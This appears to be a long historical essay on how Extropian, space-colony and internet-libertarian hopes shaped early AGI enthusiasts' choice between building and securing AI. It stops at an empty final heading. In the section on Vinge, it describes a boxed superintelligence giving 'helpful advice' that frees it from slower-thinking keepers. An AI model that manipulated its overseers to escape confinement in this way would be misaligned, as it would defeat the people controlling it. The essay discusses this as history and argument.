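# How techno-utopian motives drew early enthusiasts to build AGI rather than secure it

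## Who the early AGI enthusiasts were and what they could choose to work on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Between about 1988 and 2010, most AI researchers wrote programs for particular tasks and paid little attention to either. Only a small circle, much of it outside universities, seriously discussed general machine intelligence. Many in that circle came from movements that hoped for space settlement, radically longer lives and a free internet. These hopes are techno-utopian, meaning that the people who hold them think technology can radically improve the human condition and that bringing this about is an urgent duty.

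Some critics, including former insiders, argue that these hopes led the enthusiasts to build AGI rather than secure it. The same movements also produced the first people to work on AI safety, which complicates this argument.

### The Extropians and the people around them

The Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation of libertarian transhumanists, was the closest thing the early AGI enthusiasts had to a central organisation. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. *Transhumanism*, by the anthropologist Farman (2022), traces the word to a 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley and the organised movement to California in the 1980s, where many members of a space-settlement group, the L5 Society, later joined the Extropians. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) reports that the first issue of the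 magazine *Extropy* came out in 1988 in 50 copies, and that the magazine had several thousand subscribers by the time it moved to the web in 1997. The Extropians also started an email list in 1991 and held their first conference in 1994.

AI was one interest among several. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), a membership notice, listed the Institute's goals as extending life, augmenting intelligence, improving rational thinking, moving "off-planet" and developing artificial intelligence, and did not indicate that AI mattered most. A reporter for The Observer (1995) found programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians packed into an apartment in Culver City. The movement also had some standing in academic AI. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the field's founders, gave the keynote at its 1995 conference.

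Eight people recur in this history. Max More, a philosopher from Bristol, co-edited *Extropy* and ran the Extropy Institute. Eric Drexler, an engineer, argued for molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) in *Engines of Creation* in 1986. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* that robots would succeed humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no formal schooling after about age thirteen, joined the Extropians list in his teens and co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Ben Goertzel ran AI start-ups and organised the first AGI conferences. Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had worked for Goertzel, later co-founded the London company DeepMind. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal,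 put money into both the Singularity Institute and DeepMind.

They mostly knew one another, or at least one another's work. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people the economist Robin Hanson invited to an online debate about the singularity, including More, Drexler, Moravec, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Minsky and the statistician I. J. Good. An invitation is weak evidence of agreement, and Hanson also invited outsiders such as the economist Hal Varian. But a comparable list today would probably leave out thousands of people.

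A second email list, SL4, grew out of the first. Its name stands for "shock level four", the highest level in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* (Foresight Institute), which ranks people by how strange a future they can contemplate calmly. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, and Yudkowsky was a senior associate there. SL4 had a moderator and a narrower purpose than the first list. Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, which invited members to their first live chat, on a server that the Extropy Institute lent them.

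### Vinge's singularity

The singularity is the point at which someone creates smarter-than-human intelligence and the future stops being predictable. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its standard form in March 1993, at a symposium in Ohio that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. NASA's *Vision 21* (1993) describes the symposium's purpose as encouraging thinking about the sciences needed to explore and develop space over the next thousand years. Moravec gave another of the keynotes.

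Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Once something smarter than people drives progress, he argued, progress speeds up, and that intelligence can build a still smarter successor in less time than the last one took. Good had described the same loop in 1965 and added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought Good had passed over the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

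Vinge asked, if superintelligence could not be avoided, "can events be guided so that we may survive?" He rejected most of the answers he considered. He argued that advances in automation bring such economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure somebody else got there first. Drexler had proposed confining a superintelligence and using its results under inspection. Vinge replied with a thought experiment about a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. Vinge also doubted that building rules into the machine would work, because rules strict enough to be effective would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

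That left the hope of choosing good initial conditions. Vinge suggested giving more weight to "intelligence amplification", meaning better networks and interfaces that raise people's abilities. He had expected this to be clearly safer than AI but admitted that he could no longer say so, because humans evolved a taste for deadly competition and a mind built from scratch might be gentler.

Vinge's text offers support to both sides of the later dispute. He called himself a technological optimist but listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible outcomes, so anyone in the circle who had read this central text knew of the danger by 1993. Ignorance of it cannot explain much of what they did afterwards. But readers who accepted his claim that bans and safeguards would all fail had little reason to work on safeguards and some reason to try to build AGI first.

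### What there was to work on

Capability work aims to make AI systems able to do more. Safety work aims to keep them from causing serious harm, including by keeping them under control and giving them acceptable goals. The two overlap, since someone who designs the goals of a self-improving program is doing both. In this period, much of what counted as either consisted of essays.

Most Extropians did neither, and a person could be as utopian as anyone in the movement without working on AI. More's main interest was life extension, and he later ran Alcor, which freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, both on Hanson's list, worked on cryptography and digital money. *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, by the historian Taillandier (2021), separates cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence as projects with partly conflicting ideas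 of who or what makes the future: individuals who remake themselves, the market, or a rational adding-up of everyone's long-run interests.

AI stood out from the other options because of an argument that working on it could replace working on all of them. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky thought it best to skip ageing, nanotechnology and the other puzzles and build a computer smart enough to solve them. It would begin as a seed AI, a program less able than a person at first but designed to improve itself until it was superintelligent. Someone who accepted this argument could see almost any goal, such as a longer life or a colony on Mars, as a reason to work on AI.

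In April 1999 Yudkowsky opened a mailing list for people interested in bringing about the singularity "as fast as possible", according to the charter in *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999). He had heard repeated complaints that the Extropians never discussed what to do now and that none of them had the resources to do it. Since the pool seemed "oversupplied with brains relative to money", he would relax the entry standards for any millionaire with a slight interest. The charter set out eleven subject tags for matters such as publicity, business plans and requests for equipment, but none for the dangers of AI. It also excluded discussion of philosophy, ethics and whether a given future is desirable, except for brief ethical objections to specific proposals.

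This is among the most direct evidence for the view that enthusiasm pushed safety aside, but it is easy to read too much into it. Yudkowsky called the excluded questions legitimate and sent them back to the Extropians list, and he banned tips on personal improvement at the same time. He wanted a list that busy people would read. Still, a member who thought the project was too dangerous to rush had no obvious place to say so at length.

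There was also no safety profession for such a member to join. Good had proposed an association to study the implications of superintelligence as early as 1970, but surviving records show nobody being paid to work on the problem full time in the 1990s. Building AGI was not a thriving field either. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on the subject and dropped the working title "Real AI" as too controversial, and that Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. It later emerged that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) warned that such machines, together with nanotechnology, could set off an arms race and a war.

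The builders organised around the name AGI. After a workshop in Bethesda in 2006 they planned a full conference, and Goertzel (2007) forwarded the call for papers to the SL4 list. The call described how AI researchers had set out to build thinking machines, found the task very hard and retreated to narrow problems. The organisers wanted to return to the original goal, and above all they sought projects with a theory, an engineering plan and some results. The conference, AGI-08, was held in Memphis in March 2008. Judging by their titles, only one of its 41 full papers and position statements concerned ethics, a design by Ronald Arkin for keeping lethal military robots within rules. The wider questions went to a workshop with nine papers, including J. Storrs Hall's "Engineering Utopia" and Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", which became a founding text of AI safety. Safety was therefore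 discussed only at the edge of the meeting, but this may owe little to utopian hopes, because many of the speakers were university computer scientists presenting the kind of technical work that is usual at their conferences.

The term "AGI" remained slightly risky to use in public for some time. A profile carried by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder at DeepMind, hesitating before he said it on a San Francisco stage in 2010.

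The main dates are these:

- **1988:** More and T. O. Morrow publish the first *Extropy*.
- **1991:** The Extropians email list opens.
- **March 1993:** Vinge presents his singularity paper at the NASA-sponsored symposium.
- **1994:** The Extropy Institute holds its first conference.
- **1997:** Gubrud uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in print.
- **1998:** Bostrom and David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association.
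- **April 1999:** Yudkowsky launches the Singularitarian list.
- **July 2000:** The Singularity Institute begins.
- **About 2002:** Legg suggests "AGI" as a book title.
- **March 2008:** The first AGI conference meets in Memphis.
- **August 2010:** Hassabis names AGI as his subject in San Francisco.

### Three claims in one

The thesis that techno-utopian motives drew people to build AGI rather than secure it conflates three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

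Evidence that people voiced utopian hopes before they took up AI would support the claim that those hopes brought them into the field. The claim would be weaker if they were already programmers who liked hard problems and adopted the utopian vision later.

The steering claim is that techno-utopian hopes led people already in the field to work on capabilities rather than safety. It is the hardest claim to test because it requires a comparison. Evidence that the builders were utopians would not support it if the early safety researchers were utopians too. Supporting it would require showing that, among people who had a real choice between the two kinds of work, those with stronger hopes were more likely to choose capabilities. Before about 2000, that choice barely existed.

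The danger claim is that the hopes lowered people's estimate of the risk. If it is true, hopeful people should have rated the danger lower than others who had the same information. Vinge is evidence against it, but he is only one case. The danger claim also does not follow from the steering claim, because a person may rate the risk very high and still keep building, believing that somebody worse will otherwise do it.

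### The evidence and its weak points

The richest source is the public archive of the original Extropians email list, which holds some 130,000 dated messages by about 2,000 authors, written before anyone knew how things would turn out. It begins only in 1996 because subscribers had agreed to keep earlier posts private, so the five years in which the movement formed its habits are mostly unavailable. The archive is also large enough to contain a quotation supporting nearly any thesis, and the people who posted most were not necessarily the ones who went on to build anything.

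Founding documents show what people were prepared to commit to. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* promises that he will spend his life making the plan real. But such texts are recruiting material, and they go out of date quickly. According to a note on the plan, much of it had become obsolete once the Singularity Institute existed. The Singularitarian charter carried a standing disclaimer in which Yudkowsky warned readers that he was not telling them everything he thought he knew.

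Memoirs and portraits describe motives that plans leave out, but hindsight can distort these accounts. Yudkowsky turned from building AI to making it safe in the early 2000s and has since written about his younger self as a warning. This gives him reason to make his early views sound more reckless, and more a matter of temperament, than they may have been. Goertzel's essay of 2000 is contemporary, and he knew several of the people, but he was a critic of their politics and a rival builder of AI. Scholars' accounts need checking too. Farman writes that the Extropy Institute dissolved before the World Transhumanist Association began in 1998, but the institute's *Conferences & Summits* page lists events in 1999, 2001, 2004 and 2005.

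Surveys could provide the comparison needed to test the steering and danger claims, but hardly any exist from the period. The large polls of AI researchers came after 2010, when most of the field had no connection with the Extropians. Pollsters mainly asked when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to end badly, and seldom asked researchers why they had gone into AI.

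## What the space-colony movement passed on to AI enthusiasts

Many of the Extropians had earlier belonged to the L5 Society, whose members hoped to live in space. The space-colony movement arose partly in response to *The Limits to Growth*, a report presented in March 1972 by the Club of Rome, an association of businessmen, politicians and scientists. The report used computer simulations to argue that industrial growth could not continue at its existing pace and that new technology would only delay the crisis. Scientists and economists attacked its methods, but it still set off a fierce argument over whether governments should hold the economy steady, regulate population and perhaps curtail personal freedoms, as the historian McCray recounts in *California Dreamin'*.

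### O'Neill and the L5 Society

Gerard O'Neill was a Princeton physicist who had tried and failed to become an astronaut. According to a history on the National Space Society's website, he worried in 1969 that his students were growing cynical about science, and he wanted to show them that technology could do good. He asked the best of them whether a planet's surface was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. O'Neill came to think it was not, because lifting people and materials off even a small planet takes a great deal of energy, so he proposed building colonies in open space instead.

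O'Neill published his proposal for space colonies in *Physics Today* in September 1974. Miners on the Moon would feed a mass driver, an electromagnetic catapult that throws material into space, where workers would turn it into huge rotating habitats. In 1975 he added solar power stations, which would beam energy to Earth and help pay for the colonies. He put the cost of the first colony at about $30 billion, not far above the $25 billion the Apollo programme had cost, but his estimate relied on optimistic projections from NASA. According to Wikipedia's *L5 Society*, transport was about 300 times too expensive for settlers to pay their own way, as the Plymouth and Mormon colonists had.

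The plan also had political appeal. Distillations' *A Future without Limits*, a review of McCray's book *The Visioneers* (2013), reports that O'Neill saw colonies as a way to avoid the near-totalitarian controls that the Club of Rome seemed to require. If people and factories could leave Earth, nobody would have to ration growth.

Keith and Carolyn Henson, a couple who ran a small technology firm in Tucson, gave a paper on space farming at O'Neill's 1975 conference. That August they founded the L5 Society, named after a point on the Moon's orbit where a colony could stay in place without using fuel. It began a newsletter in September, and its stated long-term goal was to disband at a mass meeting in a colony. "I wanted to be one of the people who change history," Keith Henson recalled to Michaud (1986) for *Reaching for the High Frontier*, a history of the American pro-space groups. Mark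 Hopkins, later the society's vice-president, had spent his school years looking for a way to travel faster than light. At Caltech he decided he would not be the one to find it, so he switched to economics and did most of the economic work for O'Neill's 1975 summer study.

By Michaud's count, the society grew from 126 members in November 1975 to about 9,500 in 1984. McCray says it never had more than about 5,000, but Michaud was writing at the time and had interviewed its officers. It had about 10,000 members when it merged with the larger National Space Institute, in 1987 according to Brandt-Erichsen (1994), a former officer of the society. Surveys found an unusually high percentage of libertarians among the society's members.

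The L5 Society's best-known victory was against a draft United Nations agreement on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The society's leaders feared that the agreement's rules on natural resources would frighten off private investors and limit settlers' freedom. In 1979 they hired a Washington lobbyist, Leigh Ratiner. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson, who later founded the Foresight Institute together, briefed congressional staff. The State Department shelved the treaty and the United States did not sign. Michaud thinks Congress acted mainly because it disliked similar rules for seabed mining, and one L5 veteran called the society "the tail on a very large dog". Whatever the society's influence, Drexler and Peterson had campaigned against an international agreement shortly before they began thinking about how to govern nanotechnology.

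### Drexler's two-sided book

Drexler was an MIT student already thinking about large-scale industry in space when a professor referred him to O'Neill. He commented on a draft of the 1974 article and became O'Neill's first research assistant on colonies. He also worked on solar sails, which use the pressure of sunlight to move through space and need extremely thin metal films. According to Distillations, the problem of making these films started him thinking about new manufacturing methods. In a 1981 paper, he argued that engineers who could design proteins could use them to build molecular machines, then use those machines to build better ones, until they could arrange atoms to specification.

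McCray uses the term "visioneers" for people like O'Neill and Drexler, who imagined a transformed society, supported their ideas with detailed calculations and sought money and supporters. Drexler called the technical side "exploratory engineering", which means designing things that nobody can yet build but that break no known physical law. The method is useful, but a sound calculation that a machine is possible does not show when anyone will build it, what it will cost or who will control it.

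*Engines of Creation* (1986) was Drexler's book for the general reader, and Marvin Minsky wrote its foreword. The book centers on the assembler, a molecular machine that puts atoms where its program directs. Assemblers that could copy themselves would make goods very cheaply, repair damaged cells and build the light, strong spacecraft that O'Neill's colonists lacked. One chapter borrowed its title from *The Limits to Growth*. Drexler accepted there that a population that keeps doubling will eventually outgrow the space it can reach, even if its settlers spread at the speed of light, but he placed the limits in the very distant future rather than the next century.

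In the book's chapter on thinking machines, Drexler expected automated engineers to work perhaps a million times faster than human ones. He discussed AI and assemblers together because he thought each would speed up the other.

Drexler also warned that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than ordinary solar cells could crowd out real ones and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Tougher artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust, a danger that became known as "grey goo". He worried at least as much about governments. A state with assemblers and capable AI could arm itself very quickly, and it might get rid of its people because it would no longer need them as workers or soldiers. Drexler expected machines to surpass humans within a few decades, and warned that unless people learned to live with them safely, the future would probably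 be "both exciting and short".

He argued that researchers should begin with assemblers that could not replicate freely, and do riskier experiments in tiny sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in. Democracies should work together to stay ahead of less careful rivals and eventually build "active shields", defensive systems that would hunt down dangerous replicators much as an immune system hunts germs. He rejected a worldwide halt because he thought no one could enforce it and those who stopped would only fall behind.

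One of the most hopeful people in the movement did this safety work seven years before Vinge's lecture. That counts against the idea that utopian hopes simply blind people to danger. However, the plan depended on the careful party developing the technology first, so anyone who accepted it had reason to hurry as well as to work on safeguards.

### What Foresight did about the danger

Drexler and Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986. The masthead of its first newsletter read "Preparing for future technologies", which emphasized getting ready for nanotechnology rather than deciding whether to have it. The founders recruited first from the pro-space movement, the community they knew best. James Bennett, a space entrepreneur who had been active in L5 and helped them start the institute, told McCray that they drew lessons from L5 and wanted something less like a mass movement.

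The organisation had roots in aerospace, but its new supporters came from the software business. John Walker, whose company Autodesk sold design software, and Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of the software company Lotus, backed Drexler's ideas. Programmers whose employers had gone public sent a few thousand dollars each. Peterson said this was because programmers were used to controlling discrete things and loved the thought of doing with atoms what they already did with bits.

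Foresight spent much of its effort promoting the technology. It held its first big conference at Stanford in October 1989, and from 1993 it gave prizes for progress towards building atomically precise products. Its main achievement in addressing the danger was a set of guidelines that grew out of a 1999 workshop in Monterey, California. The guidelines prohibited replicators that could copy themselves in the open environment, and suggested making replicators depend on a fuel or nutrient that does not occur in nature. They also discouraged designs that could evolve and recommended that developers protect the machines' instructions against errors and tampering.

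The guidelines were voluntary, and nobody was close to building the machines they covered. Many chemists doubted that anyone ever would. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, rejected Drexler's approach, and the officials who set up the American government's nanotechnology programme in the late 1990s largely ignored Drexler. So it is hard to say whether the guidelines would have restrained anyone. But they show that enthusiasts could take a technology's worst case seriously and write engineering rules to prevent it while giving prizes for progress towards the technology. Foresight saw no contradiction in this, and much early AI safety work took the same form.

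### Habits of thought

The habit of treating limits as engineering problems passed from O'Neill to Drexler to Yudkowsky. O'Neill designed a way to provide more land and energy, and Drexler proposed a better way of making things to address the cost of O'Neill's design. Yudkowsky went further by proposing to leave ageing and nanotechnology to a sufficiently smart computer, which would find the solutions itself. Each proposed tool was more general than the last and could do a wider range of harm in the wrong hands or with the wrong goals. According to McCray, the enthusiasts of the 1970s and 1980s typically asked "is it possible?" and seldom "is it needed?"

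Space-colony advocates also thought of expansion as insurance against extinction. The design podcast 99% Invisible, in its account of O'Neill, describes opening the high frontier as "ensuring the survival of the human race". O'Neill's own case rested more on energy, industry and the environment. The survival argument is that people who live in many places will not all die in one disaster. Spreading out protects against an asteroid or a plague that stays on Earth, but much less against a hostile superintelligence, which could also build rockets. AI enthusiasts who adopted the goal of surviving by spreading out could not assume it would protect them from such a system.

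The space-colony movement also passed on a dismissive attitude to critics. A pro-space slogan of the early 1980s promised the Earth to the meek and the stars to "the rest of us". In 1975, L5 members attended a conference near Houston on the limits to growth, which Keith Henson called "the gloom and doom" conference. Peter Vajk, who gave a paper there on what colonies could do for the world economy, said he had been "naive enough to think that the people there wanted a solution". Stewart Brand, the counterculture publisher who had helped to fund O'Neill's first meeting, wrote in his diary that people should "get with the program or stick to your spinning wheel". People who think this way tend to put objections down to pessimism, and may miss valid ones.

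But Brand also published bitter attacks on space colonies in his magazine, *CoEvolution Quarterly*, some by his friends. Drexler wanted better criticism, and *Engines of Creation* proposed "fact forums", public hearings in which experts on both sides of a technical dispute would question each other and record what they agreed on. He adapted the idea from the "science court" of the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who chaired L5's board in 1984. So the movement passed on some contempt for pessimists along with a few serious attempts to argue with them.

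### The military detour

In *The Spaceflight Revolution* (1976), the sociologist William Bainbridge asked how space enthusiasts got their rockets built, and he restated his answer in *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited* (2002). Visionaries such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia and Hermann Oberth in Germany worked out the idea of spaceflight, and small clubs of volunteers formed around it. He argued that ordinary commercial, military and scientific motives would not have led anyone to pay for rockets to other planets. So the movement's best organisers, Wernher von Braun in Germany and Sergei Korolev in the Soviet Union, took it on a "military detour", giving governments missiles in return for the means to develop large rockets. The movement turned into official space programmes only later. Bainbridge thought that it would probably have failed if von Braun had not built the V-2 for Hitler.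 Concentration-camp prisoners assembled the V-2, and thousands of them died.

Historians have since given the sponsors more of the credit. In *The Rocket and the Reich*, Neufeld writes that the German army took up rockets at the urging of Karl Becker, one of its own officers. The Soviet evidence supports Bainbridge better. In *The Red Rockets' Glare*, Siddiqi describes people who worked on rockets in secret while talking publicly about the cosmos, and he told Fordham University that the Soviet programme could not have happened without popular enthusiasm. Bainbridge replies that his critics concentrate on later phases, whereas the movement mattered most at the very start. He grants that how long its influence lasted is debatable.

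It seems clear that the enthusiasts needed the armies' money, but much less certain that the need was mutual. Without them, a government that wanted long-range missiles would eventually have hired other people to build them, though perhaps later, and people less interested in going on to the Moon.

Some of L5's members considered a military route to space colonies. In May 1976 Keith Henson suggested in the society's newsletter that solar power satellites could also defend against missiles. Two months later a reader replied that most members would surely not favour such a use. In 1979 Henson proposed "space forts" made of material from the Moon or asteroids, because forts of that size would justify the mining that colonies also needed. He later wrote that riding into space with the military "may not be very dignified, but it beats walking". Carolyn Henson at first opposed weapons in space,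 but changed her mind in 1978 after talking to two designers of laser defences.

After Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, a leading figure in the L5 Society, formed an advisory council on space policy with the society's support. The council had about 50 members, according to The Space Review, and its first report predicted a "quite bloodless triumph" for whichever nation owned a system of space lasers. In March 1983 Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Pournelle has suggested that the council's reports influenced Reagan's speeches, but McCray (2013), in *The Right(wing) Stuff*, doubts that ad hoc meetings in the Los Angeles suburbs shaped national security policy.

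Space-based missile defence nearly split the L5 Society. Michaud reports that many members wanted to go into space to leave Earth's conflicts behind. A small left-wing group in California, the Progressive Space Forum, had campaigned against space weapons since 1980, at first under another name, and one of its members called a new military detour "abhorrent, unethical, and dangerous". The science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl complained that most of the authors who backed missile defence were not cold warriors and only wanted to trick the military into spending money on space. At L5's convention in San Francisco in April 1984, Henson and Pournelle asked the society to endorse space-based defence. The board avoided a split by taking no position.

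The bargain failed. By the end of the decade, lasers had displaced colonies and factories as the main object of spending and new thinking on space, according to Reason's *The Conquest of the Future*, a review of McCray's book. Bainbridge himself noted in 2002 that missile-defence plans had shrunk to systems that did nothing for civilian spaceflight. Von Braun and his sponsors had both wanted a big rocket, but Henson's potential sponsors wanted to stop missiles and soon found ways to pursue this without lunar mines. A movement that relies on a patron's money therefore gets what it wants only as long as both want the same machine. The same limit applies to AI enthusiasts, whose patrons have included investors with no interest in the singularity.

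### Deudney's case against expansion

Daniel Deudney, then a researcher at the Worldwatch Institute, joined this dispute in August 1982 with a paper denouncing "the lawlessness and escapism of the frontier mentality". He later lobbied for a ban on space weapons and drafted treaty language for a group of senators to take to Moscow. In 2020, as a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, he published *Dark Skies*, in which he argues that expansion into space makes human extinction more likely.

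Deudney argues that rockets have probably made humanity less safe if ballistic missiles are counted. Enthusiasts tend to count satellites and Moon landings as the space age and leave out these missiles, which travel through space and have cut the warning of a nuclear attack to half an hour or less. He also sees dangers in further expansion. Anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Colonies would want independence, and under alien conditions their people might slowly become different species. They would have powerful weapons and no common government to keep the peace. Alternatively, a state that dominated Earth's orbit might use its position to impose a world despotism. Deudney would keep scientific probes, useful satellites and arms control, and give up large-scale settlement for the foreseeable future.

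The best reply comes from the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who argued in 2019, against a related paper by Émile Torres, that settling space is humanity's only long-term option. A species that stays on one planet will eventually die there, while self-sufficient colonies could outlive a disaster that killed everyone on Earth. If settlers reached other stars, the distances between their colonies would make war slow and costly.

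These positions conflict less than they seem to. The dangers Deudney describes are greatest in the early centuries, when colonies are near enough to fight, whereas the benefit Ćirković describes builds up over millions of years. Waiting a few centuries would therefore sacrifice little of that benefit, unless people on Earth are likely to destroy themselves in the meantime. Much of the disagreement is about how likely that is, and the same estimate matters a great deal to anyone deciding how fast to build AI.

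### Descent and resemblance

Drexler is the best-documented link between the space-colony movement and AI, and his path led to AI safety. He worked for O'Neill, wrote a book that discussed AI and its dangers, and co-founded the institute where Yudkowsky later became a senior associate. He then joined Bostrom's institute at Oxford. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, which he published there in 2019, he argued that people could get the benefits of very capable AI from many limited services instead of a single agent with its own goals.

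Moravec's connection to the space movement was weaker. Wikipedia lists him among the people for whom L5 was a focal point but doesn't describe his role there. In 1977, as a doctoral student at Stanford, he published a design for a "skyhook", a huge rotating cable in orbit that would lift cargo from near the ground. Pournelle printed a popular version in an anthology in 1979. But Moravec was already working on robots at Stanford's AI laboratory, and although he shared the space movement's interests, there is no sign that it brought him into AI.

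Books were the main link for younger people. Yudkowsky was seven when L5 merged, but as a child he read Pournelle, who had written *A Step Farther Out* (1979) in response to the Club of Rome. Farman's finding that many L5 members later joined the Extropians suggests that people also moved between the groups more broadly, but it doesn't include a figure, and most of L5's 10,000 members probably never had anything to do with AI.

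Ideas also passed from AI enthusiasts to the space movement. Bainbridge ended his 2002 essay by calling for a new space movement based on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's expectation that people will merge with computers. Members would record their personalities in a database and earn new lives on other worlds. Bainbridge expected governments to ban advanced AI on Earth and suggested that scientists might have to continue their work in space, out of reach of "terrestrial religions and governments".

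Other parallels are weaker evidence of influence. In the 1970s the psychologist Timothy Leary campaigned for space migration, intelligence increase and life extension, and all three reappear among the Extropy Institute's goals in 1997. The institute could have borrowed them, or two groups of science-fiction readers may have arrived at the same list independently. AI companies' reliance on rich patrons looks like the detour Bainbridge described, but the companies would need money whether or not their founders had heard of von Braun. The merger of Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI does not show that hopes for space lead people to AI, since one owner can have many reasons for combining two firms.

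Interest in space colonies and interest in AI may also have had a common cause. Someone who loved science fiction, was good at mathematics and lived in California in 1980 was more likely than most people to encounter both sets of ideas, and might have taken up AI even if O'Neill had never written about space colonies. By 1990, according to McCray, technological optimists had already begun to turn from outer space to cyberspace.

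## What internet libertarianism taught about risk and regulation

Stewart Brand, who had helped fund O'Neill's first meeting on space colonies, also helped create the culture of the early internet. In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), the historian Fred Turner follows Brand from the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools for people starting communes, to an early online community, the WELL, and then to the circle around *Wired* magazine. Student protesters in the 1960s had seen computers as machines for armies and bureaucracies, but Brand and his friends came to see them as tools for personal freedom that would let people form communities with little need for politics. Turner argues that in the 1990s this hope merged easily with the American right's campaign for deregulation.

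John Perry Barlow gave the outlook its best-known statement in February 1996. Quartz's *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace* describes him as a former Wyoming rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil-liberties group. President Clinton had just signed a telecommunications law that threatened people who posted indecent words online with fines of $250,000. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told the world's governments that they had no effective way to rule the internet and no moral right to do so, because its users had never consented. He also thought governments were inventing dangers as an excuse to interfere. "Many of these problems don't exist," he wrote, and where real wrongs existed, "we will identify them and address them by our means."

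Barlow was claiming that the people who build and use a technology should decide what counts as a danger. This is reasonable when they know more than officials do and will suffer most of the harm themselves, but much less so when the harm falls on other people.

Events soon seemed to prove Barlow right. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in 1997, and the web flourished without them. But the same law contained Section 230, which Barlow's *Declaration* doesn't mention. Section 230 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and much of the later internet depended on it.

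The British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron had already attacked this way of thinking in *The Californian Ideology* (Mute, 1995) as a mixture of hippie freedom and free-market economics. Their strongest objection was that governments had paid for much of the early work on computers and nearly all the early work on the internet, and hobbyists had contributed a good deal without pay, so the credit did not belong to the free market. Barlow called cyberspace "an act of nature" and denied that anyone could build it like a public construction project, although the American military had built it in roughly that way.

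Uluorta and Quill (2022), in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, emphasise technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along its own path and society has to follow. A determinist has little reason to ask whether anyone should build a given machine. The original essay was a polemic, though, and focused more on inequality than on safety. In a later interview with Schneider (2023), *Polemic Becomes Canon*, Barbrook was ambivalent about the Californians.

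### Optimism as a rule of conduct

The Extropians shared most of Barlow's politics. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) reported that they mixed Ayn Rand and the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek with science fiction, and greeted one another with "Upward and Outward!" *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) set out five principles "not only of belief but of action". One was "boundless expansion", which meant removing the political, biological and psychological limits on what people can become, and spreading into the universe without end. Another, "dynamic optimism", meant acknowledging problems without letting them dominate one's thinking.

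Fabulich (1997) reposted Max More's essay on dynamic optimism to the Extropians list for a member who had written in despair about falling behind and dying. The essay lists twelve habits. The first is "selective focus", or paying most attention to what is enjoyable and constructive. The last is to seek out people who inspire and avoid those who discourage. More added that selective focus did not mean ignoring warning signals, and he scorned people who expected things to turn out well without effort.

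His main evidence was the psychologist Martin Seligman's study of insurance salesmen, in which optimists outsold pessimists by 8 percent in their first year and 31 percent in their second. But an insurance salesman loses very little when a customer says no, so it is nearly always worth persisting. In *Learned Optimism* (1990), Seligman himself advises against optimism where failure would do serious harm, such as when a pilot is deciding whether to de-ice the plane again. Someone deciding whether to switch on a self-improving program is in much the same position as the pilot.

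The *Principles* also said that Extropians wanted to judge for themselves the risks of new drugs and other experiments on their own bodies, and would resist anyone who used the state to overrule them. This argument is strong for a person who takes an untested drug, since that person bears most of the risk, but it does not apply to someone who builds an AI that could harm people who never agreed to the experiment. More did say he favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but in the same sentence he promised not to "stifle evolutionary advancement".

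Some Extropians disliked this cheerfulness. In September 1998 More (1998), in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, proposed the new name "practical optimism" because it suggested a critical attitude rather than a mindless one. The next version, More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, adopted the name and changed "boundless expansion" to "perpetual progress". It kept the line about not letting problems dominate, which Yudkowsky opposed. "Problems *should* dominate our thinking," Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Dynamic optimism*, told More. He complained of people "blathering about the rewards" and refusing to acknowledge the dangers, especially deliberate misuse, and wrote that "Someone has to keep track of the threats." Three months later he opened his mailing list for bringing about the singularity as fast as possible. Members of this optimistic movement could therefore see threats without necessarily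 wanting to slow down.

### The burden of proof

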